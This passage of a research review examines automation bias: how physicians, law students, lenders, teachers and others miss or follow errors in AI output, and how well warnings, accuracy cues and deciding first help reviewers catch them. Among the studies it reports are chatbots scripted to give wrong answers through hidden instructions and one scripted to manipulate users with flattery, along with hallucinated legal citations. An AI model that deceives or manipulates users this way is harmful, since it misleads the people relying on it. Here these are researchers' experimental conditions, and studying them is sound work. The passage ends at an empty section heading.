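PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, about two thirds of the faulty AI drafts they reviewed. For each of the four faulty drafts, between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with the error. One physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

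Physicians sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). That is seven to nine of the 20 physicians for each error. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited the reply and still sent it with the error in place. They may have softened the tone or added a greeting. A hospital that counted every edited draft as reviewed would have included these replies.

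Omissions were not much harder to catch than false statements. Five physicians noticed the missed ketoacidosis, and no error was caught by more than seven. This is probably because anyone who read the parent's message before the draft had enough information to recognise an emergency without consulting an outside source. That makes the low catch rate more worrying than it would be for a faulty legal citation buried in a draft.

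The study had no group of physicians who wrote their replies from scratch, so nobody knows how many would have missed the child's condition without a draft. Participants may also have been less careful because the inbox was simulated and no patient was at risk. But the test was easier than real work in that more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Even so, the researchers suggested that the many sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant.

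### Checking against a source that seems to agree

One natural remedy is to show the evidence beside the AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when physicians read that evidence. They built an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the assistant's answer. Before giving a final answer, they had to judge whether each cited passage supported the assistant's answer.

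Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but physicians changed their answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they had started with the right one and the assistant was wrong. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that no citation supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did.

The assistant's answer was wrong, so none of those passages can have proved it. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug but lack the fact that decides the question, just as a genuine ruling on time limits may not cover the limit in dispute.

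The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. Physicians already persuaded by the assistant may have rated its sources more favourably as a result, rather than being persuaded by the sources. The passages also came with relevant sentences highlighted and without the names of the guidelines, unlike most references in practice. The finding still casts doubt on the common assumption that a linked source leads readers to scrutinise the claim.

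The way an AI system presents its answer also seems to affect how often physicians follow wrong advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists' answers matched the model's in about 30% of cases with the bare diagnosis or the step-by-step reasoning, and matched the first entry on the ranked list in 80%. A list of five may look complete and discourage radiologists from considering other diagnoses.

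Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with working alone, while the other two formats brought no significant gain. Part of the improvement arose because the model was right more often when it reasoned in steps. When Spitzer and colleagues limited the analysis to cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect.

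### Good advice that physicians set aside

Physicians also lose accuracy by rejecting correct advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, some with GPT-4 and conventional resources and others with conventional resources alone. Physicians gained almost nothing from access to the model. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

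*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials that were more favourable to physicians working with AI. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help improved diagnosis whether it came before or after the physician's own opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

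Emanuel and colleagues argued from such results in *JAMA* in August 2026 that a physician's supervision may sometimes lower accuracy, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). They cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which pairing people with a model improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. Nearly all their evidence comes from vignettes and simulated tasks, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. Average accuracy also doesn't show how many of the model's errors reviewers catch. A model working alone catches none, while the dermatology physicians kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where the assistant contradicted it.

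Whether a tool does more good than harm depends heavily on how often it is right. In the dermatology study, physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones after seeing the assistant's answer, and 23 right answers to wrong ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a worse balance among medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Of 560 assessments with AI, advice moved 29 from the wrong side of a clinical threshold to the right side and 38 the other way. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

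In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists oversaw AMIE, Google's medical AI system, and usually identified its hallucinations. The combination produced fewer errors overall. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses and often described them as mild. This figure excludes any hallucinations they missed.

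### Whether experience protects

In most studies that compare experienced readers with juniors, the experienced readers resist wrong advice better. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists rated 46% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, more than twice the share among inexperienced radiologists but far below their own 82% with correct suggestions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a stronger contrast among nine readers of brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI.

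Senior clinicians can also rely too little on AI. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 499 assessments in which a clinician's first diagnosis differed from an AI system's. Professors rejected the AI's answer about twice as often as senior residents did, but their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of those 26 cases, a slightly lower share than when senior residents rejected it.

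In each row of the table, a higher figure means more independence from the AI or the adviser.

| Study | Measure | Least experienced | Intermediate | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms rated correctly despite a wrong suggestion | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Cerebral aneurysms | Scans rated unremarkable despite a false AI finding | 23% | 47% | 63% |
| Gaube and colleagues | Physicians who rejected all the wrong advice they received | 17% (not radiologists) | – | 28% (radiologists) |
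| Middle ear diseases | Disagreements in which the clinician rejected the AI's answer | 20% | 16% | 34% |

Knowing the subject seems to protect reviewers from following wrong AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice, as were people with more confidence in their own judgement. Confidence without knowledge would presumably lead a reviewer to reject good advice as well as bad.

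Experts also gain less from the tool. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. The people AI helps most are therefore often the least able to notice when it is wrong. A hospital that gives junior staff a drafting tool because it raises their average performance still needs an expert to check the cases where the tool fails.

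## Experiments with lawyers, lenders and other knowledge workers

Wrong AI answers mislead people outside medicine too. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They could catch the mistake in seconds by adding the two prices, which is far less work than checking a legal brief.

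Some participants worked alone. Others could consult an AI chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first of three experiments, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Because they did not always consult it, the drop in score was probably larger on the questions where they did. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

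Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that a person adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, such as using a calculator for one step while still directing the rest of the work. The term overlaps heavily with the weak form of automation bias, and test scores alone cannot show that anyone surrendered. Someone who thought hard about the problem and found the chatbot's explanation convincing would get the same score as someone who copied the answer. But the effect was stronger among people who trusted AI more and among those who enjoy effortful thinking less, which fits the idea that many of them did not check the answer.

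In the second experiment, time pressure lowered people's accuracy. The chatbot made up for some of that loss when it was right, but when it was wrong it lowered accuracy with or without a deadline. In the third, participants earned cash for correct answers and received feedback on each question. Shaw said in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that both measures reduced deference to the faulty chatbot but neither eliminated it. Few professionals have these advantages, since they seldom get feedback on the drafts they review.

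Looking things up does not always protect against errors either. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong and they knew that the system made mistakes. A search counts as verification, but someone who searches for support will often find a page that seems to provide it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), advice also made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. A reviewer making the final judgement sometimes has to say "I don't know", for example when no source confirms a statement in the draft.

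### Law students who began or finished with AI

A lawyer who relies on an AI system's summary of the law may not understand the law well enough to notice when a later draft misapplies it. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and the others could use it only for the final revision. The table is based on the description of the tasks in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*.

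| Task | Time limit | Who had AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo setting out a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Early-AI group only | Memos written with AI were 50 to 70% better |
| Answer six questions without the sources | 10 minutes | Nobody | Both groups averaged about 3.9 correct answers |
| Apply the rule to a client's problem in a second memo | 60 minutes | Nobody | The early-AI group did better |
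| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everyone | Weak memos improved, while strong ones tended to get worse |

Most students were unfamiliar with the subject, which was restrictions on an object, such as a limit on its resale, that bind whoever owns it next. According to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, an Indian law firm that has written about the trial, the average memo written without AI ranked at the 25th percentile for quality and the average memo written with it at the 71st.

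Bednar and colleagues predicted that the early-AI group would do worse after losing access to the tool, but it did better. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that the advantage disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first memo. He concludes that AI helped students understand the rule and that they retained this understanding when they worked without it.

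A difference in notes would explain the figures at least as well. Students could consult their first memo while they wrote the second, so the early-AI group had better notes. The two groups did equally well on the questions they answered without notes. The trial therefore gives good evidence that early AI use did not damage understanding, and weaker evidence that it improved it.

The researchers told the early-AI group to upload the sources, which ran to about 12 pages, and ask for a synthesis. The students were then supposed to read the sources themselves, check the output against them and ask follow-up questions. Students who skipped the reading might have fared worse, but the trial did not include a group told to skip it.

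A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for the students without AI to absorb the material. Schwarcz replied that the packet had fewer than 5,000 words, that pre-testing had shown the time was adequate, and that the control group used an average of 69 minutes. But an average that close to the limit would also be expected if many students ran out of time, so the figure is less reassuring than he suggests. He argues more convincingly that lawyers often work to tight deadlines.

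The result of most concern for reviewers came from the final revision, in which the lowest-scoring memos gained nearly two points and some of the highest-scoring lost as many as eight, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. Bednar and colleagues describe the outcome in many cases as "a modest deterioration". Schwarcz suspects that students, tired near the end of a three-hour session, deferred too much to Gemini. He says that AI can change a writer's words slightly and make the meaning less precise, and that writers easily overlook this in their own text because they know what they meant. For example, "the buyer may be bound" could become "the buyer is bound" in a sentence that reads better.

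Schwarcz calls this explanation speculation, and the trial cannot confirm it. Nobody revised without AI, so tired students might have spoiled good memos on their own. Some of the pattern may also be regression to the mean. The highest scores usually owe something to luck or a generous marker, so those memos tend to score lower when someone marks a new version, while the lowest-scoring memos tend to score higher. A third group that revised by hand for 20 minutes would show how much of the decline was due to AI.

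Earlier trials suggest that the effect on strong performers depends on the model and the task. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), GPT-4 helped law students with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays, and the effect depended heavily on how good the student already was. Schwarcz says that more capable models later helped students at every level. If so, the harm in the Minnesota trial may be due more to hurried revision of careful work than to the model's limits.

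The researchers advise lawyers to use AI mainly for tasks where they can assess the output independently, and not to rely on it under severe time pressure or fatigue, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Nicholas Bednar ’16, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen, and Daniel Schwarcz Co-Author* (2026). This advice is sensible, although the trial did not vary fatigue or time pressure. It is also hard to follow, because lawyers are most tempted to use a drafting tool when they face a deadline. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in an essay that lawyers also often struggle to understand AI answers on complex or unfamiliar law well enough to evaluate them. The problem is worst for junior lawyers, who do the first round of checking in many firms.

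### Invented sources that survived review

In another trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) counted the hallucinations left in finished legal work. They had 127 law students complete six assignments, some without AI, some with OpenAI's o1-preview and some with Vincent AI, a legal research tool. Vincent AI uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means it looks up legal sources and then writes its answer from them. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that works through a problem in steps before answering, had no link to a legal database.

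Work completed with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, compared with 3 with Vincent AI and 4 with no AI, according to the 2025 working paper as quoted in vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025). If the assignments were spread evenly, each condition covered about 250 pieces of work, so the rate was roughly 4 per 100 with o1-preview and between 1 and 2 per 100 in the other two conditions.

vLex makes Vincent AI, and its announcement says that the tool hallucinates even less than people do. A difference between 3 and 4 cannot support that. The working paper's own abstract says only that Vincent AI's users produced roughly as many hallucinations as students without AI. The figure for unaided students is still worth having, because it shows that some false statements would reach clients even if nobody used AI. Courts and newspapers that count AI errors seldom have such a baseline.

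The counts include only the hallucinations that the students missed, so they don't show what share the students caught. If o1-preview's drafts contained 12 hallucinations, the students caught almost none, and if the drafts contained 100, they caught nearly nine in ten. Vincent AI's lower figure could mean that it made fewer errors, that its links to sources made errors easier to find, or both. To measure a catch rate, the researchers would have needed to save each AI draft and compare it with the student's submission.

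LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that both tools raised the overall quality of the work in four of the six assignments. The work improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, with some gains in depth of analysis for o1-preview. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. A partner who judged an associate's memo by how well it read would therefore have seen an improvement whether or not the law in it was right.

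### Hiring and lending with biased advice

Reviewers cannot detect some errors by checking each piece of work on its own. If an AI system recommends rejecting a loan application from a foreign applicant with a modest income, the recommendation may look reasonable until a reviewer compares it with the recommendations for citizens on similar incomes.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, regardless of which system it came from.

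The Commission's accounts of this experiment differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, in line with their own discriminatory preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that the overseers were just as likely to follow advice from either system, and concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Both accounts are compatible with the 55%, because a person who ignored the advice on a yes-or-no decision would still agree with it about half the time.

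This is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance, but strong evidence that overseers failed to correct a biased tool. An overseer who acts on personal prejudice lets discrimination through, as does one who defers to biased software. Switching to the fair system achieved more than human oversight did, because it reduced gender bias, though not bias by nationality.

A University of Washington experiment found a clearer effect of the advice itself. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without AI and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the advice. However, the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had no professional reason to prefer one over another, and following the recommendation would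 have seemed harmless. To catch this kind of error, a bank has to compare outcomes across many applicants, because careful review of individual files won't reveal it.

In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, researchers point to child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice. In the researchers' own experiment, though, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. One plausible reason for the difference is that child welfare workers have information about a family that the algorithm lacks. A reviewer who has only the algorithm's data has little basis for overruling it.

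### Whether people treat an AI's mistake differently

The dispute over the physician trials was whether wrong advice misleads people because it comes from a machine or because it is wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made a comparison that could help settle this in an experiment with teachers, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed the education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. Some experts believed a person had given the score, and others believed an AI system had. The researchers also varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and measured how fairly the experts re-marked the work.

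The experts were 1,339 serving teachers in Greece. In one version described by Silicon Canals, the page showed four of five parts ticked as correct, which should have earned eight points, but the score shown was five. Teachers could find the mistake by adding up the ticks, without consulting an outside source.

Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that teachers were significantly more likely to let an unfairly harsh score stand if they thought it came from an AI system. Because the error was held constant, the difference came from the label alone. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, physicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays just as readily whether they thought it came from a radiologist or an AI system.

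The two tasks may explain the difference. Teachers know that colleagues can be harsh, so they may correct a low score from a person but assume that software applied the marking scheme consistently. Physicians have no such stereotype about radiologists' errors. If this guess is right, reviewers may look for the mistakes that a human drafter would make and overlook those that they do not expect from a machine.

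Stated distrust of AI did not protect the teachers, but enthusiasm for it may still do harm. Scientific American describes an image-classification experiment in which guidance was right only half the time. Among participants who believed the guidance came from AI, those with positive attitudes towards AI performed worse than the others. Attitudes towards AI made no such difference when participants thought the guidance came from people.

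Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's view does not by itself prevent deference. In another study that Scientific American describes, participants in a simulated drone operation classified images as showing civilians or enemy combatants, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participants' first judgements were mostly right, but they reversed them in most cases where the robot disagreed. Because they had already looked at the evidence, these reversals are closer to the strong form of automation bias than to a failure to check.

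### When review makes good work worse

Reviewers can also lower the quality of work by changing what the AI got right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. Emanuel and colleagues cited this analysis when they questioned physicians' supervision of AI.

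Popular accounts often misstate this result. Martech Zone, a marketing site, writes that combining people and AI produces worse outcomes than either working alone. The comparison was with whichever performed better alone. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person 70% and the pair 85%, the pair does worse than the model but much better than the person.

Combining people with AI led to losses in tasks where the AI alone did better than people alone. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was 73% accurate. Combinations were more promising in tasks that involved creating content, according to MIT Sloan. Working with an AI draft involves both kinds of task, because writing a brief with AI is creative, but deciding whether to accept one of its paragraphs is closer to spotting a fake review.

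Even a conscientious reviewer can leave fewer drafts correct than before. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are correct before review, *c* the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct drafts that the reviewer spoils. The share that is correct after review is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. Review raises the share of correct drafts only if the reviewer corrects more drafts than they spoil, which means (1 − *a*)*c* must be larger than *af*.

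The more accurate a tool is, the fewer changes a reviewer can make on a hunch before review does more harm than good. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 drafts, of which 950 are right, and the reviewer corrects half of the 50 wrong ones. That adds 25 good drafts. If the reviewer also introduces errors into 3% of the 950 that were right, about 28 drafts go wrong, and review leaves slightly fewer good drafts than there were before. The break-even error rate is about 2.6%. With the same correction rate, it would be about 21% for a tool that is right 70% of the time and about 0.5% for one that is right 99% of the time.

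This calculation counts all errors equally, but a hospital would gladly accept 28 clumsy sentences in return for 25 corrected doses. It also assumes that the reviewer acts on suspicion alone. A lawyer who doubts a date and opens the ruling will usually find out whether the date is right, so a false alarm takes a few minutes but leaves the draft intact. People judging whether an online review is fake have no source to check, so poor results on such tasks are stronger evidence against overruling a model by instinct than against verifying its work.

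The meta-analysis covers experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, before the models that professionals use now. Better models outperform people on more tasks, so the finding may now apply to more work. People may still be useful as checkers, though. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams tried to reproduce published findings in quantitative social science. Teams of people with AI help did better than AI-led teams, which reproduced 37% of the results on their own, but no better than teams of people without AI.

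Brodeur and colleagues conclude that general-purpose language models offered no immediate advantage for verification under human supervision, though they could be worth using where nobody would otherwise check a paper. Of all these experiments, theirs is the closest to auditing, since tracing a published figure back to the data is much like an auditor's work. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment are the nearest to compliance analysts, but they were deciding on applications, whereas an analyst who reviews an alert narrative has to find out whether its account of the customer is true. None of the experiments studied journalists as a group. An editor's check of a quotation against a recording is more like the law students' reading of their sources than the spotting of fake reviews, and the editor, like the students, has something definite to check against.

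## Tests of ways to help reviewers catch more errors

A remedy that leads reviewers to reject more wrong AI output can also lead them to reject more correct output, so a good test measures both. Some of the experiments below do not measure both. In most of them, the advice people received was wrong in a quarter or half of cases, far more often than a current drafting tool would be, and the experiment lasted about an hour or less. They are therefore better evidence that a remedy can work than that it will still work after six months of routine use.

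### Warnings and training

Warnings about a tool's weaknesses are meant to make people check its output more. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then set them related tasks. According to Scientific American, students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning had no significant effect on the mathematics problems, where few students checked the answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to mimic a real deadline. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, said the warning was "overridden by competing pressures" and by trust in AI on certain tasks.

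The effort of checking may also have played a part. A student can compare a summary with the article, but checking a calculation often means doing it again. The result is about how often students checked, and checking more often does not guarantee that they caught more errors.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high school students eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Some students first spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. These students accepted 49% of the wrong answers (over-reliance), compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 37% of the right answers (under-reliance), compared with 19% in the control group, a statistically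 significant difference.

A sample of 36 is too small to rule out a useful effect on over-reliance, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced it. The rise in under-reliance matters more when the tool is accurate. If 40 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, changes as large as those in the puzzles would lead reviewers to reject about 3 more wrong drafts and about 170 more sound ones. In an office, most rejections of sound drafts would take extra time rather than introduce errors, but they could use up much of the time the tool saves.

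General distrust may also fail to protect people against a particular false statement. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 1,223 people in which an advance warning lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article on participants' reasoning. Correcting the article's specific claims afterwards did significantly reduce that influence.

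A warning may work better when people see it while making a decision than when they see it beforehand. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative tactics, such as flattery. People given no help went along with the chatbot at 71.7% of the decision points. A warning displayed during the conversation reduced this to 53.7%, while a briefing beforehand did not reduce it significantly. Each group had only 30 people, and resisting manipulation is a different task from finding errors in a draft. The result is still a reason to put a reminder beside the sign-off button as well as in the training course.

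Even long training does not guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, flawed advice misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of training.

### Cues about accuracy

A cue attached to a particular draft can direct the reviewer to the work most likely to be wrong, unlike a general warning, which applies equally to every draft. Qazi and colleagues tested such cues in their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating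 and a traffic light for each recommendation.

According to the trial's registry entry, the researchers planned to set the light by averaging confidence ratings of the recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to the trial's abstract. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points in each. That would be roughly half the estimated loss per flawed case in the first trial, although the two trials used different models and physicians. Some of the gain may have come from the sound cases, where a favourable light could have encouraged physicians to accept good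 advice. The group received both cues together, so the result does not show which one helped. For each recommendation, the cues require only three extra queries to a model and a glance from the physician.

The light is less independent than it appears, because GPT-5.1 both wrote the advice and helped to rate it. A bigger concern is that the researchers inserted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. A model may well rate its own mistakes as correct, and other models trained on similar text may also rate them as correct. The light could therefore perform worse on errors the model makes itself than it did in the trial.

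A light that marks wrong drafts green could lead reviewers to miss more errors. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and a reviewer without a light catches half of them. With a light, the reviewer catches 75% of the wrong drafts marked red or orange but only 10% of those marked green. If the light marks 32 of the 40 red or orange, the reviewer misses about 15 instead of 20. If it marks only 20 of them red or orange, the reviewer misses 23. With these assumed catch rates, the light has to mark at least 25 of the 40 red or orange for the reviewer to miss fewer than without it.

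News readers have shown the same weakness. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* describes an experiment in which people judged headlines that an older version of ChatGPT had labelled true, false or unsure. ChatGPT identified about 90% of the false headlines, but its labels did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled false, and more likely to believe false headlines it was unsure about.

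Showing a green light only at 100% confidence makes false reassurance less likely. But if few recommendations reach that level, nearly every light will be orange and reviewers will probably stop noticing the colour.

Another kind of cue marks doubtful words in the text. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared this cue with two other remedies in an experiment with 400 people, who answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered first alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be good or bad. The table gives the results for the logic questions, leaving out cases where the first answer agreed with the advice.

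| Form of the advice | Kept their own answer when the advice was bad | Followed the advice when it was good |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 66% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 56% | 71% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| With an argument but no stated answer | 63% | 58% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between good and bad reliance, and only on the logic questions. None of the remedies significantly changed people's overall accuracy. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed reminder to lose its effect as users get used to it.

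Highlighting also has a technical weakness. It marks words to which the model gave a low probability, which reflects uncertainty about wording as much as about facts. A model may give "claimant" a low probability because "plaintiff" would fit equally well, yet give "six years" a high probability when the correct figure in the ruling is four. A lawyer who followed the highlighting would then check the harmless word and skip the wrong number.

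### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a pause to consider another diagnosis. With AI, this usually means having reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's. If the two answers differ, the reviewers have a reason to check.

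*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, reports the best-known test. The researchers asked people to choose which ingredient of a photographed meal to replace in order to cut carbohydrates, and analysed answers from 199 participants. A simulated AI was right on three quarters of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it.

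When the AI was wrong, these obstacles reduced the share of people who chose the ingredient it suggested from 64% to 48% and raised the share who chose the right one from 8% to 27%. Among people who had no AI, 49% chose the right one on these questions, so the obstacles recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by having the AI. The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports slowing people down in general but does not show that deciding first works better than the other two.

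Across all questions, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with an obstacle and 56% without. Since the obstacles helped when the AI was wrong, they must have lowered accuracy when it was right, and the averages imply a drop of about 5 points. People also rated the system as more complex with an obstacle. The more a person liked a design, the worse they tended to do on the questions where the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to which design to buy. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly on the full task, which included picking a substitute ingredient, but the others did not.

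Later tests had conflicting results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, a 2024 study, people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with incorrect AI support. The support reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. But *AI Watchdog* found no detectable benefit from making people write a reply to each warning, and it cites a test with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, all participants made their own decision before seeing the advice, but when they received plain advice that was bad, they still kept their own answer less than half the time.

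*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from having physicians give their opinion before the AI gave its own. Seventy clinicians worked on vignettes with a customised version of GPT-4, which gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, but the difference could be due to chance. Clinicians who went first scored about 9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient. They also took 92 seconds longer per case, or about 15%, in an analysis that left out six participants who had not followed the instructions.

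This result is compatible with the earlier ones, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored about as well as the clinicians who used it. Deciding first makes people harder to influence, which helps when the advice is wrong and hurts when it is right. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians rarely abandoned a correct first answer after seeing the AI's suggestions. They listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with the AI and 37.2% without it, but the AI alone did so in 77.1%, so they had rejected many correct suggestions.

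In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who went first pasted their answer into the system before it gave an analysis that was meant to be independent. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, so the software should not show the reviewer's answer to the model until the model has given its own.

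When a draft is long, a reviewer could decide first by making short notes before opening it, since writing the whole document would cancel the time saved by using AI. A physician could read the patient's message and note anything urgent, and a lawyer could write down the time limit and the main authorities from the file. These experiments did not test such notes, but the notes would give the reviewer a list to check the draft against, and omissions are hard to find without one.

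### Explanations and linked sources

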